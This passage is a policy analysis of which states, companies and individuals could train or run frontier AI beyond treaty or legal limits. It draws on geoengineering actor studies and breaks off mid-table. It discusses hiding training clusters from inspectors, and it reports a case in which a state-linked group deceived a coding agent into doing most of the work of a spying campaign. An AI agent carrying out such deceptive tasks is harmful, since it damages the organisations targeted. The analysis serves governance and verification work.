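# Who could train or deploy frontier AI outside agreed limits: types of actor, capacities and scenarios

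## What limits on frontier AI exist, and what it means to act outside them

Frontier AI means general-purpose AI systems at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Governments and companies have begun to limit how developers build and use these systems, and some researchers want a treaty that would ban the largest projects. Unilateral action here means training or deploying frontier AI beyond agreed limits without the consent of the others concerned. The limits may come from a treaty, a law or a joint commitment. The actor may be a state or a company, and it may never have accepted the limits.

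### Training, deployment and computing power

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and training is the computation that adjusts them until the model performs well. Developers pre-train a model on a huge body of data, then post-train it to adapt it to particular tasks and ways of behaving. Both stages use computing power, or compute. Researchers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the number of arithmetic operations the computers carry out. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts OpenAI's GPT-2 at 2 × 10²¹ FLOP and its successor GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵, ten thousand times as much. He defines frontier AI as the models with the largest training compute yet. That definition is easy to write into a rule, but it does not cover a smaller model that performs just as well.

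AI hardware can be measured in H100-equivalents. The H100 is a chip that Nvidia sells for AI work, and an H100-equivalent is any amount of hardware with the same performance. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets that performance at 989 trillion operations per second.

Deployment means making a trained model available for use. In public deployment, the developer opens the model to customers or to everyone, usually through an interface the developer controls. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a model available only to the organisation that built it. Stix and colleagues expect the most advanced systems to be used internally first, above all for AI research. A developer can also release an open-weights model by publishing its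 weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run or alter the model, and nobody can recall it.

### Laws, promises and talks in late 2026

There is no binding international cap on training frontier AI. The current rules are regional and state laws, which mostly require developers to assess, document and report. Companies have also made commitments of their own.

The European Union's AI Act reaches furthest. Its duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and a Code of Practice explains how signatories can meet them. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares the Act with American laws and bills as they stood in January 2026. Providers of models that carry what the Act calls systemic risk must write a detailed report when they place a model on the market, maintain a safety and security framework, and report serious incidents. They must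 also reassess a model when its capabilities change materially, but they decide which changes are material.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, which followed in December, apply to developers of frontier models and explicitly cover internal use. Both require quarterly summaries of internal use and a yearly review of the developer's own safety framework. California's law gives developers 15 days to report an incident and protects whistleblowers; New York's gives them 72 hours and requires them to register. Neither state receives the underlying test data or can independently check what a company reports. New York's law does not take effect until 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026).

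None of these laws stops a developer from training a larger model than anyone has trained before. Where regulators use compute, they require tests and reports for training runs above a set size because, as Belfield explains, governments often learn what a system can do only after its developer has trained or even released it. A company can therefore break the law by failing to report a run, even though the law allows it to build the most powerful system in the world.

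Internal deployment makes it harder to tell whether a developer is acting outside the limits. The EU Act covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use but exempts those that exist solely for scientific research and development, and Kwon and Casper regard key boundaries of its scope as untested. A frontier model used to design its successor could be covered or exempt. They also examined a US federal bill, introduced in September 2025, that would be enforced only once a developer releases a system externally. A developer that kept its best model internal would not violate such a rule, because the rule would not apply to it.

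Voluntary commitments add some limits. Several frontier companies have written safety frameworks that set out which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. Some have also signed joint pledges such as the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments. In 2025, Stix and colleagues were still recommending that the frameworks explicitly cover internal deployment. The newest joint pledge is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September 2026. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, September 2026) describes the accord as dealing with internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so a signatory could ignore it without breaking the law.

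Meanwhile, in September 2026, the United States and China agreed on what Washington calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI). It was to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both governments' statements, which provide for an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, added that he expected the two sides to share practices for testing advanced models before release. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported his remarks and Trump's reluctance in September to add guardrails for fear of losing the American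 lead.

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), a weak source because it is an aggregator's account, reports that they agreed to minimum guardrails for AI safety without discussing what superintelligence is. The only concrete item came the next day, when Bessent said that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Such a rule covers one use of AI and does not limit the size of training runs. Both sides promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

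Washington had also just tightened its curbs on AI chips, which CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists among the tests ahead for the détente. Export controls restrict what Chinese developers can train, but the United States imposed them on China, so a Chinese laboratory that trains a frontier model despite them does not breach anything China agreed to.

### What a cap on training could look like

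The most detailed proposal for a cap comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group whose researchers fear that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would lead to human extinction if anyone built it with present methods. In November 2025 Scher and colleagues at the institute published the full text of a model treaty. The United States and China would lead it, and each would hold a veto over the technical body that administers the limits. These are the main thresholds:

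| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Post-training with more than 10²³ FLOP, including any further training of models older than the treaty | Prohibited |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, written approval from US and Chinese inspectors on site, approved methods only |
| Training with less than 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
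| Holding a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents | Only in declared facilities, under monitoring |

The limit on chips supports the limit on training by making large runs slow. Sixteen H100s, at 8-bit precision and half their peak speed, perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. At that rate, an undeclared cluster of permitted size would reach the lower training threshold of 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days and the upper threshold of 10²⁴ in two years. A run the size of GPT-4's would take forty years. Sixteen such chips cost around $500,000 in 2025, so hardly any private person would exceed the chip limit by accident. The definition of a cluster also covers memory and network speed, to stop owners from splitting their chips into nominally separate sets and training across them. States would have 120 days to register every cluster above the limit and bring it into a declared facility.

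Scher and colleagues describe the cap as slightly below the compute used to train models near the state of the art in August 2025, and give as their example DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This description understates how low the cap is, since GPT-4, a model from 2023, took twenty times the cap. Between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. The draft lets people keep using these models, because many have open weights and a ban on running them would not work. It forbids only large further training.

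The argument for such a low cap is that algorithms keep improving. Scher and colleagues rely on an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. After three years at that pace, a training run at the cap would achieve as much as a run 27 times its size did at the start. The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training. In urgent cases, the head of the technical body can change thresholds immediately for thirty days, after which the two leading powers must agree. The limits could thus shift within a month, and a project that was lawful when it began might then breach them. The draft presumes that any unauthorised development above the limits aims at superintelligence, whatever the developer's stated purpose. The technical body can authorise exceptions for activities such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

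Scher and colleagues call their figures guesses and concede that the political will for such a treaty does not exist. They sketch a path towards it that starts with joint declarations, then adds secure channels between officials and advance notice of large training runs, and only then moves to negotiations over a ban. The talks of autumn 2026 fall early on that path. Belfield proposes a less drastic scheme, in which an international agency would check national rules for frontier AI and chip-producing countries would agree to sell advanced chips only to states that pass. Large training runs would be legal with a regulator's approval.

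### Four meanings of "unilateral"

If a cap like this came into force, an actor could end up outside it by cheating in secret, withdrawing openly or never having joined. A company can already drop a voluntary promise. The training run might look the same in each case, but the legal position and the sensible response would differ.

Cheating is the clearest case legally, because a party has broken an obligation it accepted. Iran belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1970 agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, and it enriched uranium without declaring the activity. Intelligence from other members helped international inspectors uncover it. The counterpart in AI would be a forbidden training run on a hidden cluster. The other parties could respond through the treaty's procedures, which in the draft by Scher and colleagues range from a request for clarification to inspections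 and sanctions, but someone would have to find the project before it finished. A company may also deceive its own government. The draft makes each state responsible for everyone in its jurisdiction and requires a government that discovers a forbidden run to halt and report it. Other states would then need to know whether the government had been deceived or had knowingly allowed the run, because a deceived government would be a partner in stopping the project.

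A state can also withdraw openly, and the law is at least partly on its side. Arms-control treaties commonly allow a party to leave if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. North Korea left the NPT and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006; the UN Security Council imposed sanctions, but North Korea continued its programme. Scher and colleagues keep the exit clause but require a departing state to give twelve months' notice and, within that time, surrender its large chip clusters or make them permanently inoperable. A government leaving in order to race seems very unlikely to comply, but its refusal would put it in breach while it was still a member, and the others would have some warning. They would also have to consider why it was leaving, because a state that leaves over another's cheating may come back if the cheating stops. The United States, for example, gave Russian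 violations as its reason for quitting the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles in 2019.

A treaty binds only the states that consent to it. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the NPT, so they did not breach it when they acquired nuclear weapons. If a non-member trained a model above the cap, members could not accuse it of a violation, but they could offer it reasons to join or refuse to sell it chips. The draft also authorises force as a last resort, against members and non-members alike, on the ground of self-defence. That clause would settle how members treat one another after an attack, but it could not remove a non-member's right under international law to object or defend itself.

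A company can drop a voluntary promise without anyone's permission. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had given up its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Because Anthropic had written that pledge into its own framework, dropping it strictly speaking broke no agreed limit, even if others had counted on it. Abandoning the White House accord would come closer to breaking one, since six companies and the government signed it together, but the remaining signatories would still have no legal claim. Rivals and customers can complain about a dropped promise, but a government that wants to enforce one has to turn it into law.

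## How geoengineering researchers classified potential unilateral actors

No binding cap on frontier AI training exists, so there is no record of anyone breaking one. Researchers who study solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting a little sunlight back into space, have faced a similar lack of evidence for more than a decade. With almost no cases to study, they developed several ways to classify who might act alone on a matter that concerns everyone.

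### Cheap cooling and the lone actor

The most studied method is stratospheric aerosol injection. Aircraft would carry a sulphur gas into the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather, where it would turn into fine droplets that reflect sunlight. Large volcanic eruptions have the same effect. After Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991, the Earth cooled by about half a degree Celsius over the next year or two (Parson 2013, *Climate Engineering in Global Climate Governance*). The droplets fall out of the stratosphere, so aircraft would have to keep replacing them. Because the greenhouse gases stay in the air, Dove, Horton and Ricke (2021) do not count the method as a long-term substitute for cutting emissions. If the injections stopped abruptly, the warming they had masked would return quickly, an effect known as termination shock.

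The direct cost is low by the standards of climate policy. In 2013 Parson put it at a few billion dollars a year for offsetting the average warming projected for this century, and noted that some commentators treated it as zero. *Governance of Highly Decentralized Nonstate Actors* (Reynolds and Wagner, 2019) cites a 2018 calculation in the same range: more than $30 billion for the first fifteen years of a programme that grows over time, or upwards of $2 billion a year on average. *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?* (Horton, Smith and Keith, 2025) gives a much higher figure for a large deployment, tens of billions of dollars a year, from a calculation Smith published in 2020. These direct costs are for aircraft that nobody has yet built, and they exclude sanctions, compensation and the defence of airfields.

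At such prices one actor, whom economists call a free driver, might set the temperature for everyone. The World Economic Forum's *Are we at risk from rogue geoengineering?* (2013) raised the prospect of a rogue state or individual hijacking the technology. In 2008 the political scientist David Victor had already described such an individual, a rich, self-appointed protector of the planet whom he called "Greenfinger" after a James Bond villain. In October 2021 the first US National Intelligence Estimate on climate change called unilateral testing or use "a growing risk", according to *We Need an International Agreement on Climate Intervention*. Parker (2018), in *Stopping Solar Geoengineering Through Technical Means*, traces the worry both to cost and to a judgement that other countries might have few means of stopping a determined deployer. The law would not help them much, because any state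 could legally conduct most forms of climate engineering over its own territory or the high seas, as Parson found in 2013. A state that went ahead would therefore be more like a country that never joined a treaty than one that cheats on it.

Some authors still infer capacity from price. Martin and Moore (2025), in *Geoengineering Wars and Atmospheric Governance*, describe stratospheric injection as within the financial means of many states and even of non-state actors. They may well be right, but deployment takes more than money. Parson argued in 2013 that commentators had overstated the danger from small states and private actors, and he counted only "a dozen-odd" powerful states that might be able to act alone. Reynolds and Wagner add that $30 billion is little for many governments but a great deal for a billionaire. The largest private fortunes now exceed that sum several times over, but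 even their owners cannot order aircraft that no company makes, and they would also need airfields, crews and a government willing to let them continue. Reynolds and Wagner cite the legal scholar Daniel Bodansky, who expected states to treat a private attempt like terrorism and respond with police and soldiers.

### Actor, capacity and context

Rabitz (2016), in *Going Rogue?*, studied unilateral geoengineering, which he says nobody had examined systematically before. His framework distinguishes types of actor, their capacities and the contexts in which they make decisions. He applies it to stratospheric injection and to ocean iron fertilisation, which means adding iron to the sea so that plankton grow and take up carbon dioxide. He develops several short-term and long-term scenarios in which an actor could conceivably be both willing and able to affect the climate, and concludes that some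 of the scenarios that worry the public are implausible.

Assessing willingness and capability separately is useful because an alarming scenario is plausible only if the actor has both. A billionaire may be willing to act but have no aircraft, while the government of an aerospace power may have the aircraft but see no reason to quarrel with its allies over using them. The word "rogue" obscures this difference because it describes how others would regard the act, not whether the actor could carry it out.

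### From ten capable states to two

Horton and colleagues have studied capacity most thoroughly. They define the task first, because who could carry it out depends on what it involves. The deployment they specify would be global and uninterrupted, and would make the planet 1°C cooler by 2050 than it would otherwise be. It would cool the planet by about 0.5°C per decade, more than twice the current rate of warming. They chose this scenario, which they do not consider sensible, because influential commentators were contemplating something close to it and because it is at the outer limit of what is politically realistic.

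Horton and colleagues next consider technical capability, which they define as the ability to deliver enough aerosol at the right altitude and latitudes, continuously and without help from others. Balloons, rockets and tethered hoses have been proposed, but Horton and colleagues see a rough consensus that aircraft are the most likely means, based on cost and engineering. To cover the globe, aircraft would have to inject in the tropics and subtropics, where the stratosphere begins highest. They would need to carry heavy loads, with engines that keep burning in very thin air, and no such aircraft exists. The programme would require one to ten million tonnes of sulphur a year and a fleet of just under a hundred to several hundred planes.

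Only a small group of established aerospace companies could design and build this fleet. These companies depend heavily on their home governments for orders and finance, so Horton and colleagues think none would take part in something its government opposed. This rules out private actors and leaves ten states. Greenfinger would have to buy his planes from one of these companies, and the companies could not go ahead alone either.

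The deploying state also needs secure airfields at low latitudes in both hemispheres. Horton's 2024 article *Unilateral Deployment*, written for the sunlight-reflection website SRM360, explains that deployment in only one hemisphere would shift the tropical rain belt away from the cooler hemisphere, and tropical rainfall there could fall sharply. The table shows what Horton and colleagues found for each state.

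| State | Leading airframe makers | Leading engine makers | Suitable airfields today |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Boeing, Lockheed, Northrop, Gulfstream | General Electric, Pratt & Whitney | Yes |
| China | COMAC | Aviation Industry Corporation of China | Yes, through projects abroad |
| France | Airbus (with Germany), Dassault | Safran | Yes |
| Russia | United Aircraft Corporation | United Engine Corporation | Yes, but future access is uncertain |
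| Germany | Airbus (with France) | MTU | No |
| United Kingdom | None listed | Rolls-Royce | Yes |
| Japan | None listed | Ishikawajima-Harima | No |
| Canada | Bombardier | None listed | No |
| India | Hindustan Aeronautics | None listed | Perhaps, given its position |
| Brazil | Embraer | None listed | Yes |

Access to airfields doesn't rule out any of the ten states, since Germany, Japan and Canada are rich and influential enough to obtain it. The gaps in the middle columns are a bigger problem. Horton and colleagues ask which states could act without help, yet by their own list only five of the ten have both a leading airframe maker and a leading engine maker, and one of those five, Germany, shares its airframe maker with France. They acknowledge that no country is self-sufficient. The list also covers only leading firms, and a determined government might build up the missing half of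 its industry in time. Even so, it is generous to count ten states as able to act alone.

The last step reduces the ten to two. A state that cools the planet against strong opposition must withstand sanctions, diplomatic pressure and possibly force, and Horton and colleagues hold that only the United States and China have enough power of every kind to do so. They give India as an example of a state that does not. Its large pharmaceutical industry relies on ingredients from China, its armed forces rely on equipment from Russia, which increasingly depends on China, and its digital infrastructure is exposed to American and Chinese cyberattack. If both superpowers objected, they could make an Indian programme almost impossible to carry through.

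Horton and colleagues classify both superpowers as able to proceed against strong opposition, but they think the outcome of a contest between the two cannot be known in advance. They expect a large deployment to happen if both powers support it and not to happen if both oppose it, and they find much the same pattern in three Cold War disputes over shared spaces. If the two disagree, the dispute could feed a wider conflict. If neither cares much, the other capable states have more room to act, but Horton and colleagues only mention this case and do not pursue it.

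### How far the count depends on its assumptions

That last step depends mostly on bipolarity, the condition in which two states far outweigh all others. The economic figures fit this description. At purchasing power parity, China's output in 2023 was about $33 trillion, America's about $27 trillion and India's, the next largest, about $13 trillion. Military spending fits less well. The United States spent about $916 billion, China $269 billion and Russia $109 billion, so the gap between first and second was wider, in dollars and in proportion, than the gap between second and third. Horton and colleagues reply that China has built its strength on its economy, as the Soviet Union built its own on its armed forces, and that superpower status depends on combined strength across many fields. That is reasonable, but China's ability to protect distant airfields remains less certain than its ability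 to pay for them.

Horton and colleagues assume that bipolarity will last until at least the middle of the century, though they grant that India might close the gap. Bipolarity would have to last longer than that for their argument to hold, because the cooling would peak only around 2050 and a programme that cannot stop without termination shock would need protection for decades afterwards. The filter is also of little use for assessing a weaker state backed by a superpower. If Brazil went ahead with American approval and against Chinese objections, the case would fall under superpower disagreement, for which they offer no prediction.

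The researchers acknowledge that the size of the deployment affects the count even more. They describe a smaller programme that would measurably change the stratosphere worldwide, yet be modest enough for its sponsor to deny causing significant cross-border harm, the threshold in international law. All ten states could begin one, and the superpowers might not care enough to intervene. Governments would then be arguing about an existing programme, and expanding it later might become easier or harder. The filter also leaves out regional interventions. The Center for Climate & Security's *Climate Intervention at High Latitudes* (2026) builds a security scenario for 2030 around a region that the 1°C deployment leaves aside. "Only two" is therefore the answer for the largest and fastest deployment anyone seriously discusses. A list of actors able to break a limit on AI training would likewise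 depend on the size of the training run it assumed.

### States around the Arabian Sea

The strongest states may have the capacity to act alone but little reason to do so. Horton argues in a 2024 article for SRM360 that the benefits of a cooler climate would be uncertain, take years to appear and be shared by the whole world, while sanctions or military strikes would come quickly and fall on the deploying state. He concludes that a powerful government that wanted the cooling would be more likely to form a coalition or seek a global agreement than to act alone.

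Keys and Bell (2024) look for states to which this reasoning might not apply. In earlier work Bell and Keys (2023) had pointed out that nearly all climate simulations assumed perfect coordination among governments. Their later framework starts instead from a state that finds its present or near-future climate intolerable, and it narrows the field by four conditions:

- the state has the capacity to deploy stratospheric aerosols;
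- it has a motive to change its local climate;
- it can be confident that the deployment would last and might have the intended effects;
- it is insensitive to global condemnation.

The states that meet all or most of these conditions are concentrated near the Arabian Sea. Of the ten states Horton and colleagues consider technically capable, only India has a coast there, and neither of the two states they class as superpowers does.

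The results differ partly because the two studies treat opposition differently. Horton and colleagues treat it as an outside force that the deploying state must be strong enough to defeat, which favours the largest powers. Keys and Bell treat it as condemnation, which a government may or may not mind. A middling state that already lives with foreign disapproval does well on that test, whereas a rich democracy with many allies might fail it despite having every aircraft it needs. The studies also differ on motive. Horton and colleagues leave it aside, so a country where heat is becoming dangerous ranks no higher for that reason. Finally, Keys and Bell look for actors that might start a programme, which takes less than cooling the whole planet by a degree and keeping it there.

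Keys and Bell are the better guide to who might start cooling the planet first, and Horton and colleagues to who could still be doing it ten years later in the face of resistance. Some of the states that Keys and Bell have in mind might start and then have to stop, because a government that is indifferent to condemnation can still have its runways bombed. Horton and colleagues identify two states that could keep going, but they give no reason to expect either to start.

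Officials from the region have so far expressed more worry than ambition. Ajay Sood, the Indian government's principal scientific adviser, warned that solar geoengineering might concentrate power in rich countries or in non-state actors of the global north, according to Nexus Media News. Malik Amin Aslam, a former Pakistani climate minister, said in the same outlet that even small tests in his region would need collective monitoring, which he called impossible between Pakistan and India. These two public statements are weak evidence of what governments would do in a disaster, but they suggest that a neighbour's reaction could matter as much as the world's.

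Climate scientists have begun to use such frameworks in their models. Diao, Keys and colleagues (2024), in *A model study exploring the decision loop between unilateral stratospheric aerosol injection*, simulated deployment by a geopolitically plausible initiator and then two separate reactions to the resulting climate. This improves on assuming a single world government, but the motives are still about climate. *It's Not the Climate, Stupid* criticises most scenario work for this, since a state might also deploy for national security or commercial advantage. Selecting potential deployers only by how much they suffer from heat would miss such a state.

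### Four kinds of initiator

Both filters sort only states, but an exercise at a summer school in Banff, Canada, in August 2019 also covered private actors. Reynolds and his fellow organiser Parson describe it in *What if someone just does it?* (2021). About sixty participants from sixteen countries spent three days in eight teams. The organisers wrote four scenarios, set in 2040 in a world where the climate was worsening faster than expected, and gave each to two teams. The teams played advisers to governments or other influential bodies, proposed a response, criticised each other's proposals and revised their own.

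The initiator was a coalition of rich middle powers in the first scenario, a group of states highly vulnerable to climate change in the second, a grassroots movement of citizens launching small balloons in the third, and an alliance of convenience between a few large fossil-fuel and technology companies in the fourth.

The organisers struggled to construct private interventions that would both affect the climate significantly and seem plausible to participants. The initiator would have to keep going for years, and major states would have to refrain from shutting the project down or taking it over. Money was not the obstacle. Reynolds and Parson conclude that only relatively powerful states or coalitions could mount a serious challenge. The exercise is weaker evidence than a test because it recorded what informed people found credible, and Parson had held much the same view since 2013. It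 does show that the organisers could not write a convincing private scenario, even though they had every reason to want one.

Coalitions looked more credible than states acting alone. *A Scenario of Solar Geoengineering Governance* (Schenuit, Gilligan and Viswamohanan, 2021) describes a coalition of nine "vulnerable states": India, South Africa, Egypt, Mexico, Saudi Arabia, Iran, Nigeria, Venezuela and Australia. In the scenario, they reveal that they have secretly run a tiny programme for three years. They will keep it at that level for two more years, then expand it on their own if the world has not agreed on a deployment. One of the two teams in the exercise, which advised a bloc of great powers, proposed splitting the coalition by quietly offering India a permanent seat on the UN Security Council, because it thought India gave the group its legitimacy. India is also the only one of the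 nine on Horton and colleagues' list of technically capable states, so without it the coalition would have lost its leading aircraft industry. A coalition can combine one member's factories with another's desperation and a third's indifference to criticism, so assessing states one at a time would miss such a coalition.

Reynolds and Parson were surprised by how little confrontation the teams proposed, though they allow that the set-up of the exercise may have produced this result. They expected a real challenge to unfold over several years of bargaining, in which the first injections would be meant more to send a political message than to cool the climate, and the initiators would give up some control to gain partners. The team that wanted to detach India had also considered military measures and counter-geoengineering (technology to cancel the cooling) in case its demands failed.

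### Balloons and the small releases so far

Reynolds had earlier developed the idea behind the grassroots scenario with Wagner. Most doubts about private geoengineering concern a single actor with a fleet and an airfield, which a government can find and close. Reynolds and Wagner asked what would happen if there were no central operation. Hobbyists already launch balloons that cost $25 to $50 and lift 5 to 10 kilograms above 20 kilometres. Such balloons, filled with sulphur dioxide and designed to burst at the right height, would deliver the gas for about $5 a kilogram, roughly four times the cost by aircraft. Enthusiasts could coordinate their launches online and raise money from the public. The police would struggle to trace those involved, much as they struggle with illegal drugs, and some governments might not want to try.

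The scheme would be difficult to carry out at the scale required. Reynolds and Wagner calculate that a hundred million balloons in a year, each releasing about 10 kilograms of material, would cool the Earth by about 0.1°C in the following year. At $5 a kilogram, this would cost about $5 billion for a tenth of the cooling that Horton and colleagues assume, and the droplets would need replacing the year after. Lifting enough material for an appreciable effect would take more helium than the world now supplies, although another lifting gas might work. Badly distributed launches could be useless or harmful. Reynolds and Wagner think the scheme is technically and economically feasible, but they are unsure whether enough people would take part.

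The two Banff teams that worked on the idea were more doubtful. *Reflections on a hypothetical decentralized grassroots deployment solar geoengineering scenario* (Pasek, Morrow and colleagues, 2021) starts from the scenario's figure of 500,000 tonnes of sulphur a year. Sulphur makes up half the weight of sulphur dioxide, so a balloon carrying 5 to 10 kilograms of the gas delivers 2.5 to 5 kilograms of sulphur, and the movement would need 100 to 200 million successful launches a year. More than one person in every hundred on Earth would have to launch a balloon each year. Both teams thought this unlikely, "perhaps even absurd", without government backing. They also noted that a movement of that size would be noticed even though an individual launch may escape notice, and by then states would be deciding whether to tolerate it. Pasek and colleagues find it more plausible that such a movement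 would leave the climate unchanged but still make a provocative political statement.

The few private releases so far have been small. In 2012 a company owned by a Haida village off Canada's Pacific coast, working with the American businessman Russ George, spread about 100 tonnes of iron sulphate at sea to feed plankton. They hoped to increase salmon numbers and sell carbon credits. Satellites recorded a bloom, but the project did not establish that the ocean had stored carbon for long. Canada's environment ministry later investigated. The case shows that a village can afford to intervene in a patch of ocean, but an intervention of that size is far from altering the climate.

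Ten years later the American start-up Make Sunsets released balloons in Mexico, each with a few grams of sulphur dioxide, too little to have a measurable effect on temperature. The balloons had no tracking equipment, so the founder could not say whether they had reached the stratosphere. The smallest programme that Horton and colleagues consider would need about two million tonnes of the gas every year, more than a hundred billion times as much as one balloon held. Make Sunsets needed neither permission nor much money to begin, and the Mexican government announced a ban only in January 2023, after the launches had become public. The company then moved its balloons to Nevada. Its launches showed that a private actor can start releases on this small scale without asking and move to another country when one objects.

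## A classification of actors for frontier AI

Rabitz sorted potential geoengineers by type, capacity and decision context, and the same three headings work for AI. AI researchers have mostly listed actors for other purposes, such as planning inspections or ranking threats to national security. These lists seldom separate what an actor could do from what it might want to do.

### Existing lists of actors

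Aaron Scher, the lead author of the model treaty, has since asked how governments could check that nobody carries out forbidden AI research. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, has three kinds of violator in mind:

- covert state projects, which are very good at security, may run secret data centres and may be unknown to inspectors;
- established developers such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, which are well known, highly skilled and generally law-abiding;
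- rogue academics and other researchers with few resources, who may act from ideology and would make progress slowly or through a new approach to AI, if at all.

This list suits an inspector, who can place auditors inside a known company but has to find a secret project first. It leaves out governments that break a limit openly, people who steal a finished model, and owners of chips. Scher suggests elsewhere that the police might use sting operations to catch chip owners willing to rent or sell to a secret project.

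Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, divide threats to national security into rival states, rogue actors and uncontrolled AI systems. Their rogue actors are terrorist groups and small pariah states. Because they focus on threats to a country, these actors matter mainly as users of AI. A terrorist group, for example, could use an existing model to help make a biological weapon without training anything. Grouping terrorists with pariah states is awkward for a limit on training, because a pariah state has territory, a power grid and police who can keep foreign inspectors out, and a terrorist group usually has none of these. Companies have no category of their own, although they note that some of the most powerful corporations already finance several "AI Manhattan Projects".

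*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) separates producer states, in practice the United States and China, from dependent states, which are all the others to varying degrees. Its main example of dependence is from June 2026, when the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain licences before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone, including businesses and government users in allied countries.

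Some dependent states have more influence than others. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but whose market, regional influence or regulators affect how others deploy their models. France and Canada are boundary cases because Mistral AI and Cohere train general-purpose models there, but use too little compute to count as frontier developers.

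Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, instead classifies actors by whether they belong to an agreement. He assumes that China and the NATO countries sign, while some states with much less, but not negligible, capability stay out. In the crisis he considers representative, one of these outsiders obtains enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit, and a member then wants to withdraw to stay ahead. An actor too weak to lead could therefore still cause an agreement to collapse.

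Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, regard well-resourced states as the primary threat to agreements between governments. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU* (GPUs are the chips that do most AI computing), do not classify actors. They ask only whether capacity to break the limit exists outside inspectors' control, and they point out that more actors will have this capacity if dangerous capabilities come to need less compute. This is a sound way to plan a search, since a hidden cluster is a problem whoever owns it, but it does not help to judge which owners would use their cluster for a forbidden run or which could carry on after discovery.

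### Training, further training and use

Most of these lists treat frontier AI development as one activity. But an agreement might restrict training new models, further training existing ones and using finished ones, and each requires different resources.

Training a new frontier model requires the most resources, because the developer needs a very large cluster, a lot of data and engineers with rare skills. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people matter to frontier development.

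An actor who trains an existing model further starts from finished weights and needs compute only for the additional training. The model treaty's limit for post-training is a tenth of its limit for training, so sixteen H100s, the most anyone could keep undeclared, would reach it in about ten weeks, compared with about two years for the training limit. An actor needs the weights to do this, which is why open-weights models and stolen models matter so much.

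Running a finished model requires its weights and comparatively few chips, though more than a home computer has. Kimi K3, an open model released by the Chinese company Moonshot AI in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. At one byte each, they fill 2.8 terabytes. A standard H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so one copy needs about 35 chips, which would cost around $1.1 million at the 2025 price. Compression can halve the number of chips. A university or a medium-sized firm could afford to buy them, but most private enthusiasts would have to rent.

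A user can also deceive the company that hosts a model, which requires neither training a model nor stealing its weights. Woodward and Rogoyski report that a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state convinced Anthropic's coding agent that it was doing defensive security tests. The agent (an AI system that works through a task in many steps, using software tools) then carried out an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work in a spying campaign against about thirty organisations.

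AI also differs from geoengineering in how long an actor must withstand opposition. A state that cools the planet must keep its aircraft flying for decades, whereas an AI developer can copy, hide or publish the model's weights once training ends, and opponents who act after that can no longer undo the result. A developer that only wants to have the model or publish it therefore needs political capacity until training is complete, while one that wants to sell access needs it for as long as it sells.

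### Seven types of actor

The table combines these lists with Rabitz's headings. Its three tasks are training a new frontier model, training an existing one further and running a finished one. Judgements without a named source are marked "inferred" and are based on what the tasks require and on how states and firms usually behave.

| Actor | Technical capacity | Political capacity | Decision context |
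|---|---|---|---|
| Superpower | All three tasks; Woodward and Rogoyski put the American and Chinese share of compute for frontier systems at about 90% | High; Finke sees reputation as the main restraint, Hendrycks and colleagues see sabotage by rivals | Fear that a rival will gain a decisive lead, according to Hendrycks and colleagues |
| Other state or coalition of states | Inferred: can adapt and run open models; a few could train models below the frontier | Inferred: too weak to resist both superpowers, stronger with one as patron | Dependence on models that a producer state can withdraw, according to Woodward and Rogoyski |
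| Leading developer | All three tasks; Scher calls such firms highly competent | Inferred: little against its own government, much with its support | Competition, shareholders and limited cash, according to Belfield; respect for the law, according to Scher |
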